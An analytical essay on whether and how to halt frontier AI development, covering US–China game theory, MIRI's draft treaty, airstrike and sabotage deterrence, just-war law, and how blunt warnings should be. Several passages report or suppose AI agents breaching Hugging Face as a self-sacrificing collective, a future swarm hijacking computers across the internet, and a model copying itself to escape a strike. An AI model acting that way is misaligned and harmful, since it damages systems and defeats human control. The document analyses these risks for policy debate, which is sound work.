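The country does better to rush if its rival rushes and to go slowly if its rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But expectations can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, because a government that is sure its rival will cheat has a reason to rush, which gives the rival a reason to rush too.

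But small changes to the example bring the dilemma back. If the country values a world led by its rival at less than 11 points, it does better by rushing even when the rival goes slowly. The same happens if going slowly only cuts the risk to 40%, because the bottom-right score drops to 45. So the argument about China depends partly on whether a slowdown would make AI much safer and on how bad we think permanent rule by an authoritarian state would be compared with extinction. Carlsmith thinks people worried about safety have been too reluctant to admit this second trade-off. He also notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless and won't want an agreement.

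A country that acts alone and is unwilling to fall behind can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is far shorter than that. If he is right, a long halt by the US alone would mostly determine who builds superintelligence, without preventing it from being built.

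Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, nevertheless wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks a pause would show China that the US is serious, and the two could then negotiate a joint slowdown. The US would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing would use up part of the US lead, but the US could limit the loss by deciding beforehand how long to wait, which a permanent ban would not allow.

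### Overhang and secret projects

Belrose also warned of an overhang, meaning unused progress that builds up during a halt. Chips would improve and researchers would find more efficient methods, so AI would jump forward when the halt ended. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve three times during a two-year halt. If the halt stopped only training, the first company to resume could do with its old chips what once took eight times as many.

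Such a jump would usually still leave AI no further ahead than if nobody had stopped. But people would lose time with the models in between, from which they could have learned what goes wrong before the stakes got higher. This is a good objection to a six-month pause that ends for everyone on a fixed date, but it is much weaker against a halt that ends in steps. Carlsmith would have each new level of AI meet its own safety standard, so that the race doesn't simply resume when the halt is over. He also expects methods to improve more slowly during a halt, since researchers would have less compute for experiments.

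Better methods are a bigger problem when some developers ignore the halt. At the rate above, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leaders stood still. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. The eight-month estimate has a range of five to 14 months, so the first figure could be anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Automated research could shorten that time.

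Governments can find large data centers, but a small team working on algorithms is much harder to spot, especially in a rival country. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing a ban at home, since governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts it could do so for decades. Like Bostrom, he fears the surveillance it would take to rule out every secret project.

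A halt that lets development resume once the next system is shown to be safe also creates a security problem. Someone has to check that system, and that may mean seeing a company's most valuable secrets. A regulator within one country can protect them. But an international body would employ people from rival countries, and each government would expect its secrets to leak, perhaps into someone's hidden AI project. A complete stop avoids this problem but provides no way to approve a safe system, which Carlsmith thinks makes governments less likely to adopt it.

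### Can safety research continue without new models?

Belrose argued that alignment researchers make progress by testing methods on real systems, and that a pause would leave them with only old systems to test on. Amodei agrees that this was a good objection in 2023. He writes that studying the alignment of the models available then was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because the models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree.

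He thinks current models are completely different and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That makes the old objection much weaker against a pause on training, because researchers would still have the models they most need to study. It remains a serious objection to shutting down every large computing cluster, since experiments on large models also need a lot of compute.

We don't know how far these experiments would get. A method that controls today's models might fail on a superintelligence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's researchers are finding it harder to measure what new models can do. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. Some people are so pessimistic about the current approach that they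 would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith thinks technical work to make AI safe is worth trying even if alignment turns out to be hard, so he disagrees with those who would give it up to campaign for restraint.

### Amodei's change of position

In January 2026, Dario Amodei still called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, untenable in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that if one company didn't build it, others soon would, and that if democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. The most he hoped for was that denying authoritarian countries chips would give democracies some time to be more careful. He also criticized people who had called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them.

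By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the breach of Hugging Face. He described OpenAI's agents as a fanatically devoted collective in which some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

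METR's assessment later supported the first reason, at least for Anthropic. The second includes a forecast that nobody can check yet. Neither reason resolves his January objection that other countries would carry on. He now answers that America can slow down somewhat without losing its lead, provided it keeps advanced chips from China.

Amodei hasn't changed his mind about stopping. His November essay compares the view that AI carries some fixed probability of disaster to rolling "grim cosmic dice", and says that careful companies can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. His disagreement with Lifland is therefore largely about how long alignment will take. If Amodei is right, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but if the work needs a decade, America can't slow down enough and still stay ahead of China.

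### Those who want more, and those who want less

Amodei's first measures are small even by the standard he has set. Lifland's group modeled how long they would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all office work. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, the first milestone would arrive about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its research would continue in the meantime. Lifland suspects this last figure is slightly too low, and all these estimates are medians of wide ranges.

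These delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, but they may still be worthwhile. Under the previous section's break-even for people now alive, even a five-month delay needs to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Häggström is scathing about Amodei's proposal to slow down. He had compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop the car. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He assumes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

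Häggström's comparison is persuasive if the cliff is close and the driver learns nothing by moving. Amodei thinks the driver can see more as he goes, and that another car will reach the cliff first if he stops. To answer him, Häggström would need to propose an agreement that stops both cars. The computer scientist David Krueger and MIRI also want to halt AI development. MIRI accepts that a worldwide halt would mean giving up America's lead and useful AI, and would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but thinks racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

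In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise of this debate. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, particularly where mistakes can kill people. They also deny that a more intelligent system automatically gains power over people, and argue that companies can keep control with ordinary methods such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs. They think governments should make society more resilient, and that restricting who can build AI would concentrate it in a few hands.

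Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden unemployment. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately and use them to build the next ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also didn't have to wait for a customer to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have stopped the attack, and that METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers. The main disagreement is whether ordinary security measures would stop a system much more capable than the people who designed those measures.

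### What milder measures could achieve

Whether a milder measure is enough depends on how large the risk is. Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in return for AI's benefits. To reach that level, a measure would have to remove a third of a 3% risk, four fifths of a 10% risk, or 96% of a 50% risk.

Liability requires the fewest new rules and institutions. Companies would have to pay for harm caused by their negligence, which would give them a reason to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But no court could award damages after human extinction, and a company can't pay more than it owns. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that liability isn't enough alone, and agrees.

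Outside auditors can find what a company has missed or would rather not disclose. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers regularly publish reports on their overall risk and hire independent evaluators, which goes further than the laws of California and New York. METR, one such evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the company's models posed little catastrophic risk in July, but thought they might already have passed an early warning threshold. METR had no power to act on this concern, and Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

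A licensing system would give someone that power. Carlsmith thinks a company whose mistakes could kill everyone should make a safety case at least as detailed as those required for nuclear plants and airliners, and that continuing without approval should be illegal. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's training, internal use and release. Lifland supports this, but he expects bitter arguments over individual decisions because nobody has a reliable way to assess the risk. The value of a license would depend on the quality of the tests behind it, because an AI regulator would have to approve systems unlike any that came before, whereas aviation regulators know from experience what makes planes crash.

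Limits on automated AI research avoid some of these arguments, because a regulator can check whether a company has waited 90 days, or how much compute it uses for research, without first proving that a particular model is dangerous. This is one reason Lifland's group prefers caps on research compute to blocking models one at a time. But such limits slow safe work as well as dangerous work, and they help only if the delay is long enough for researchers to learn something.

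The last alternative is a pause that begins when a warning sign appears. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes such a scheme. Whenever a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops certain work, and other developers are told and stop related work too. They resume only after someone has studied the danger and put safeguards in place. This avoids a needless halt if the danger never appears, and it answers the objection that governments would be stopping AI on a guess.

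Anthropic's experience shows how such a plan can go wrong. Its policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarizes this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is doing the research. METR thought July's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. Twenty days later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait and again rejected a pause. A warning threshold is of little use unless people agree beforehand what must happen when it is met, and someone other than the company decides whether it has been.

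Nobody has measured how much any of these measures would lower the risk, so the levels in this table are rough judgments. They are again based on 2% as the highest risk people would accept.

| Measure | Might be enough if the risk starts at | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Under 2% | Smaller accidents come first and teach companies to be careful |
| Outside auditors | 2% to 3% | Companies fix what the auditors find |
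| Licensing | A few percent, perhaps 10% | Tests catch dangerous models, including those in internal use |
| Limits on automated research | A few percent, perhaps 10% | Alignment needs months of extra work and not many years |
| Pause at a warning sign | About 10% | The sign appears in time, and rivals stop too |
| Coordinated halt | Tens of percent | China takes part, and researchers use the time well |

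Someone who accepts Irving's 50% can't rely on any measure above the last row, unless several together would remove nearly all of the risk. But that person still has reason to support the milder measures now, because a government that wants to halt AI later will need inspectors inside the companies and a way to limit their compute. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". Someone who puts the risk at 3% can also support these preparations without supporting a halt yet.

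## How would a halt be enforced, and could military force be justified?

Inspectors and limits on compute are easiest to set up inside one country. A worldwide halt would also need them in countries that distrust each other, along with a way to deal with a government that refuses to take part. The most detailed plan is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The US and China would lead it, and other countries would join later.

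The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and supervision, and nobody could go above 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* gives a separate ceiling of 10^23 for further training of a finished model. OpenAI used more than 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is more than ten times the main ceiling. People could keep using existing models.

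To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find the chips. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to move them into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so clusters too small to monitor pose little danger for now. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity use and informants to look for undeclared chips. New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC makes them on machines that only one company, ASML, can build.

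Counting chips would soon stop being enough if research continued. Better methods have recently been cutting the compute needed for the same result about threefold a year. At that rate, a legal training run four years from now could achieve what takes about 80 times as much compute today. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips and on training across scattered computers. It exempts narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, about 5,000 of whom work at the leading companies, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

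The inspection rules would let the US and China each block inspections of their own sites. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if an Executive Council approved the inspection unanimously, and the council's first members are the US and China. Each would therefore have to rely on its own spies to catch the other breaking the rules. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, instead has a council of 15 countries that approves inspections by majority vote. No single country could block those inspections, which might make the great powers less willing to sign.

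### What would happen to a country that refused

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what MIRI's draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware. Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but members may skip them in an emergency.

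The draft requires members that use force to limit harm to civilians where practical, name their targets publicly, state what would make them stop, and stop once the danger is over. They may not use a strike to change a regime or keep territory. But any member with "credible evidence" may act without asking the Council, which reviews the decision only afterward. Since the Council decides by consensus, the US or China could presumably block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

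These rules also apply to countries that never signed. A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target. Other members promise not to retaliate for a justified strike, but countries outside the agreement, which are the most likely to be attacked, have made no such promise.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes

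Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal more bluntly in TIME in March 2023. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium. He wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wrote that allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

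Some critics thought Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear attacks. According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, he wanted the world to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that kept researching the technology. Two days after the essay appeared, he answered that he had meant conventional strikes. He said governments should destroy the data center even if the country that owns it has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate with them. In his view, the other side would then be the one to start any nuclear exchange. He added that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

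The essay's wording supports him, since a government can run a risk of nuclear war without intending to start one. Vice's headline is fairer than its article, as he did rank preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear war. That ranking isn't extreme in itself, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave billions of people alive. The dispute is over how likely each outcome is and whether a strike would prevent extinction.

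Vice also argued that an American or Chinese strike on the other's data centers would start a war, and Yudkowsky's clarification doesn't remove that danger. Yudkowsky had in mind a case where the US, Britain and China all believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia refuses to stop. Such a coalition could isolate a single holdout. Neither his proposal nor MIRI's draft includes a good way to respond if the US or China cheats.

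### Does every treaty rest on force?

Yudkowsky's main defense is that he was only being honest about what laws and treaties involve. People who defy a law go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thinks it is unfair to accuse someone of promoting violence for admitting this. He also distinguishes lawful force by governments from unlawful force, and he rules out attacks by individuals.

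He is right that someone who asks for a binding worldwide ban should say what happens to a country that ignores it. But governments uphold most treaties without armed force, because they want others to comply or fear losing trade. This doesn't always work. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions. The sanctions didn't stop the program, as MIRI's team points out, so a treaty without force behind it can fail, and with AI one such failure might be fatal.

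The comparison with domestic law is weakest for countries that never signed a treaty. A law binds citizens who don't agree to it, but in a democracy citizens elect the legislature, and a court judges the case. Two powerful countries that write a treaty have no such authority over a third. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that a threat to strike an outsider would be extraordinary.

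He and MIRI's team also want the threat to be explicit, because a government that doesn't know what will provoke an attack may provoke one by accident. This is sensible if the threat works, but a government may refuse to comply because it thinks giving in to one ultimatum would invite others. Americans can judge how likely compliance is by imagining how they would respond if China ordered them to close their data centers.

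A country that expected an attack could also put its chips underground, spread them over many sites or seek nuclear weapons of its own. These precautions would make the next violation harder to detect and more dangerous to stop. The intelligence behind an attack might also be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count planes or missiles, and that capability tests are often inaccurate. They also expect AI to make deception easier, including by third parties, so someone who wanted a war could try to plant evidence of a secret training run.

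### Sabotage without a treaty

Other writers think states will attack each other's AI projects whether or not anyone signs an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect any great power to act against a rival that is building an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would spy on the project and sabotage it secretly, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb its data centers only as a last resort. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing.

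Unlike MIRI's plan, MAIM doesn't depend on governments believing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They only need to fear a rival that controls it. MAIM also requires no shared council or agreed limit on training. Each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, which makes the arrangement easier to start but also much easier to misread.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly calls for a response. A rival may not see the progress at all. If it attacks, the victim can rebuild the data center or move the training elsewhere. The attack could also escalate, since the US declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders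 might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage doesn't have to resemble nuclear retaliation to work. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which aim to disable the project before it succeeds. They propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take only days or weeks.

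The events of 2026 make this red line look harder to use. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would have the harder task of judging from outside when AI had stopped assisting researchers and started replacing them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that MAIM and the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed both work only if outsiders can notice dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system.

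Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the expense of protecting a project from sabotage would slow it down, and that refusing all talks and inspections would reveal the country's intentions. These drawbacks may deter a government that wants a modest advantage, but they are less likely to deter one that thinks it will lose everything if it comes second.

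MAIM also depends on data centers remaining easy to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if data centers became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But a company that leaves itself vulnerable to Chinese sabotage may also be vulnerable to thieves, who could steal a dangerous model.

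Their best argument is that the danger of war comes from the race itself. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a rival might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop the US from gaining permanent dominance, even without MAIM or a treaty. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might strike early in a crisis if it feared, even wrongly, that AI would soon let an enemy find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. So we should blame a halt only for the risk of war it adds to the one we already face. A treaty that stopped both sides might even reduce the total risk.

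Some researchers want to make an attack unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and wouldn't slow American AI. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack. But resilience against a rival state may not protect against a misaligned superintelligence, so these plans address the danger of war better than the danger of extinction.

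### The law and ethics of striking first

The UN Charter forbids governments to threaten or use force against other states, so the deterrent threats in MAIM and MIRI's draft need a legal justification even if nobody carries them out. The Charter allows force in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51), and the Security Council can authorize force in response to a threat to peace. MIRI's draft appeals to Article 51 and argues that self-defense may have to begin before a superintelligence exists because of the scale and speed of the threat.

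Lawyers distinguish a pre-emptive strike, against an attack that is about to happen, from a preventive strike, against a danger that may arise later. Many accept pre-emptive strikes in narrow circumstances, but few accept preventive ones. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set the classic standard for pre-emptive strikes after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the Caroline, in 1837. He said the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation.

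A training run just above MIRI's ceiling would not come close to meeting Webster's standard. Companies have for years sold models trained with far more compute without causing human extinction. A wide margin of caution makes sense for a safety limit, but crossing that limit is a poor reason for a military strike. The companion draft makes this problem worse by treating all unauthorized development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a government only wants a better translation system.

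The legal case for force would be much stronger against a country whose AI was already designing its successors and seemed weeks away from superintelligence. By then, however, an airstrike might be too late, because the system could have copied itself to other computers. Some lawyers would therefore ask whether this is the last opportunity to act, instead of how imminent the harm is, but a government can nearly always persuade itself that its last opportunity has arrived.

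Just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on when war is permissible, is somewhat more flexible. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allowed a country to strike first if its enemy clearly meant to harm it and was actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. A country building superintelligence would be preparing something dangerous, and waiting might be fatal. But it would usually mean no harm, and might believe it was about to cure cancer. Force may still be justified, just as we may use force to stop a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel and is heading for a crowd. But we would have to be confident that the car was going to hit someone, and people disagree about whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe.

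Just war theorists also ask who has the authority to decide. The UN Security Council could authorize a strike even without an armed attack, but the US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. It might therefore act against a small country that built a secret data center, but it could not authorize force against any of those five, which include the two countries that lead in AI. A treaty can't provide that authority either, because the UN Charter overrides other agreements and a treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't joined it.

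Force also has to be a last resort. A coalition that included the US and China could stop selling chips to a holdout, cut off its access to foreign data centers and seize its companies' assets. These measures would work best against a country that still needed to buy chips, and could fail against one that had already stockpiled them. Sanctions can take years to work, while a training run can finish in months. This makes MIRI's exception for emergencies understandable, but the exception could become an excuse to skip the milder steps every time.

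### What earlier strikes achieved

Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's destruction of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, in June 1981. He thinks that without this strike Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The UN Security Council, including the US, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

Historians have since found evidence that Israel's strike on the reactor may have increased the danger. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that it triggered a secret weapons program that hadn't existed before. The strike strengthened Iraq's determination, though it also forced the country onto a slower and harder technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The program ended only because Iraq lost the Gulf War and inspectors then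 dismantled it over years of intrusive inspections.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 showed how hard it is to tell whether military force has worked. Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the US attacked too, partly to disable the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterward estimated one to two years. The strikes damaged the plants, but Iran responded in July by suspending its cooperation with international inspectors. The inspectors could then no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

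Other attacks seem to have worked better. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. The US and Israel reportedly used the computer worm Stuxnet to wreck many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. MIRI's draft cites Stuxnet as a precedent, along with Operation Desert Fox, the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Desert Fox is an awkward precedent because it was meant to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction, and American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpiles and ended its nuclear program in 1991.

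AI hardware may be easier to suppress than a nuclear program. Iraq could look for another way to enrich uranium, but a country without access to TSMC and ASML would struggle to replace thousands of advanced chips. MIRI's team estimates that building the infrastructure from nothing could take a decade or more. A trained model is harder to suppress because it is a file, and bombing the data center that produced it achieves little if someone has already copied it.

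None of these strikes hit a country with nuclear weapons. The US considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1964, before China had tested a bomb, and decided against it. So these cases give some idea of whether a strike would delay a small country's AI project, but almost none of how Russia or China would respond to a strike on its own territory.

### An illustrative calculation

Proportionality requires us to compare the harm a strike might do with the harm it might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike on a data center has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 60% of humanity. That death toll is close to a 2022 estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between the US and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. The expected loss from the strike is then 5% × 60% = 3% of humanity, or about 250 million people.

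Suppose also that the strike would halve the chance that this data center leads to extinction. The strike then breaks even if that chance is 6%, because halving it gives the required reduction of 3 percentage points.

| Chance that the data center leads to extinction | Expected lives saved by the strike | Expected lives lost | Net result | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
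| 50% | 25% of humanity | 3% | Saves about 1.8 billion | 42% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3% | Loses about 40 million | 4.2% |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 3% | Loses about 230 million | 0.3% |

The three rows roughly match Irving's estimate, the usual median among AI researchers and the superforecasters' median. But those estimates cover the risk from AI development as a whole, and we need the risk from one data center. If a dozen other projects are racing toward superintelligence, destroying one might barely change the total risk, even for someone who shares Irving's view. The first row is realistic only if nearly everyone else has already stopped. So the same strike could be defensible as a way to enforce an almost universal halt but pointless in the world of December 2026.

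The break-even also changes a great deal with the other two assumptions.

| Chance that the strike starts the nuclear war | Break-even if the strike removes 90% of the risk | If it removes half | If it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 6% | 30% |
| 20% | 13% | 24% | Never |

If the strike leads the country to rebuild in secret, as Iraq did after Osirak, it may remove very little risk or even add some. Unreliable intelligence also reduces the risk a strike can be expected to remove. Suppose a suspected site would carry a 50% risk if the reports were true, but there is only a one in ten chance that they are. The risk is then 5%, and the strike fails the test. Against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, the chance of nuclear war might be far below 1%, and the ordinary deaths and damage from the attack would matter more.

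Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths would have a lower threshold for accepting a strike. If extinction is ten times as bad, the break-even point falls from 6% to 0.6%, and a large enough multiplier would justify bombing almost any data center on a slight suspicion.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that a threat to strike could be well worth making even if the strike itself would do more harm than good. Suppose a credible threat has a 90% chance of persuading a government to shut down a data center that carries a 5% risk. The threat alone then removes 4.5 percentage points of risk on average. The coalition has to carry out the strike only one time in ten, at an average net loss of 0.05 points.

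But the other government can do the same calculation. It knows that once it has refused, the coalition would lose more by attacking than by backing down, so it has reason to treat the threat as a bluff. The coalition could commit itself beforehand, which is partly the purpose of a treaty with explicit penalties. But if the other government doesn't believe a real commitment, the coalition has bound itself to launch a strike that it expects to do more harm than good.

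## By what standards should the tone of a warning be judged?

Many people who reject a halt object partly to how its supporters talk. They call the warnings hysterical or cultish, and the people giving them answer that politeness won't save anyone. These complaints mix up three questions: whether a warning is true, whether the speaker's evidence justifies such strong words, and whether the words persuade anybody. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right."

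The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that when a book claims AI companies are about to kill everyone, the only question that matters is whether the claim is true. That is correct for readers who can evaluate the argument. Most people can't, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker. If the speaker exaggerates the things they can check, they have reason to doubt the things they can't.

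We also can't wait to see who was right. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2035 at 95% and another puts it at 10%. Survival is 18 times as likely on the second person's view (90% against 5%), and if it happens, people will remember the first person as a crank. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to credit the first person's warning. We therefore have to judge the wording of a warning by the evidence the speaker has now.

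### The case for bluntness

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges people who fear AI to say so plainly, even if they work in politics. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by a view and treat the view as disreputable. He describes a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

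Soares judges courage by what people say, not by how rudely they say it. One sentence he offers as a good example is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He objects when someone who fears superintelligence talks only about terrorists with bioweapons, or argues that even a tiny chance of catastrophe deserves attention while privately thinking the chance is large. The second habit also needlessly invites the charge of Pascal's mugging. A commenter noticed that his good examples all use the word "I", while in the bad ones the speaker presses the listener to agree.

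His main evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there wasn't time. The response surprised him, but it is weak evidence about tone because the sample is tiny, most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and nobody showed a more cautious version of the book to a comparison group.

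Soares also criticizes the timid wording of SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction and write rules to match. One of them drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that he and the drafter both took the same events as support for what they already believed. But he is right that a demand looks odd when it doesn't match the danger, as annual reports wouldn't if the drafters thought everyone was going to die.

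Buck Shlegeris, who researches how to control untrustworthy AI systems, asked in the discussion below the essay who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill. He thinks opinion in Washington has shifted almost entirely because AI became more capable. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. Campaigners could therefore sensibly choose different tones depending on whether they want to pass a law this year or change the public debate.

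Shlegeris also warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they lose the chance to ask why. He prefers to state his concerns plainly while signaling which parts are contentious. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

Bluntness is also official policy at MIRI, which gives three reasons for it (MIRI, 2024). First, other organizations already do the diplomatic work, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. Second, audiences are tired of political speech and notice manipulation. Third, only the full message will motivate anything as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. MIRI accepts that officials may take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term. One of its staff writes in *Communications in Hard Mode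 (My new job at MIRI)* that respectability may be overrated, "but credibility is not".

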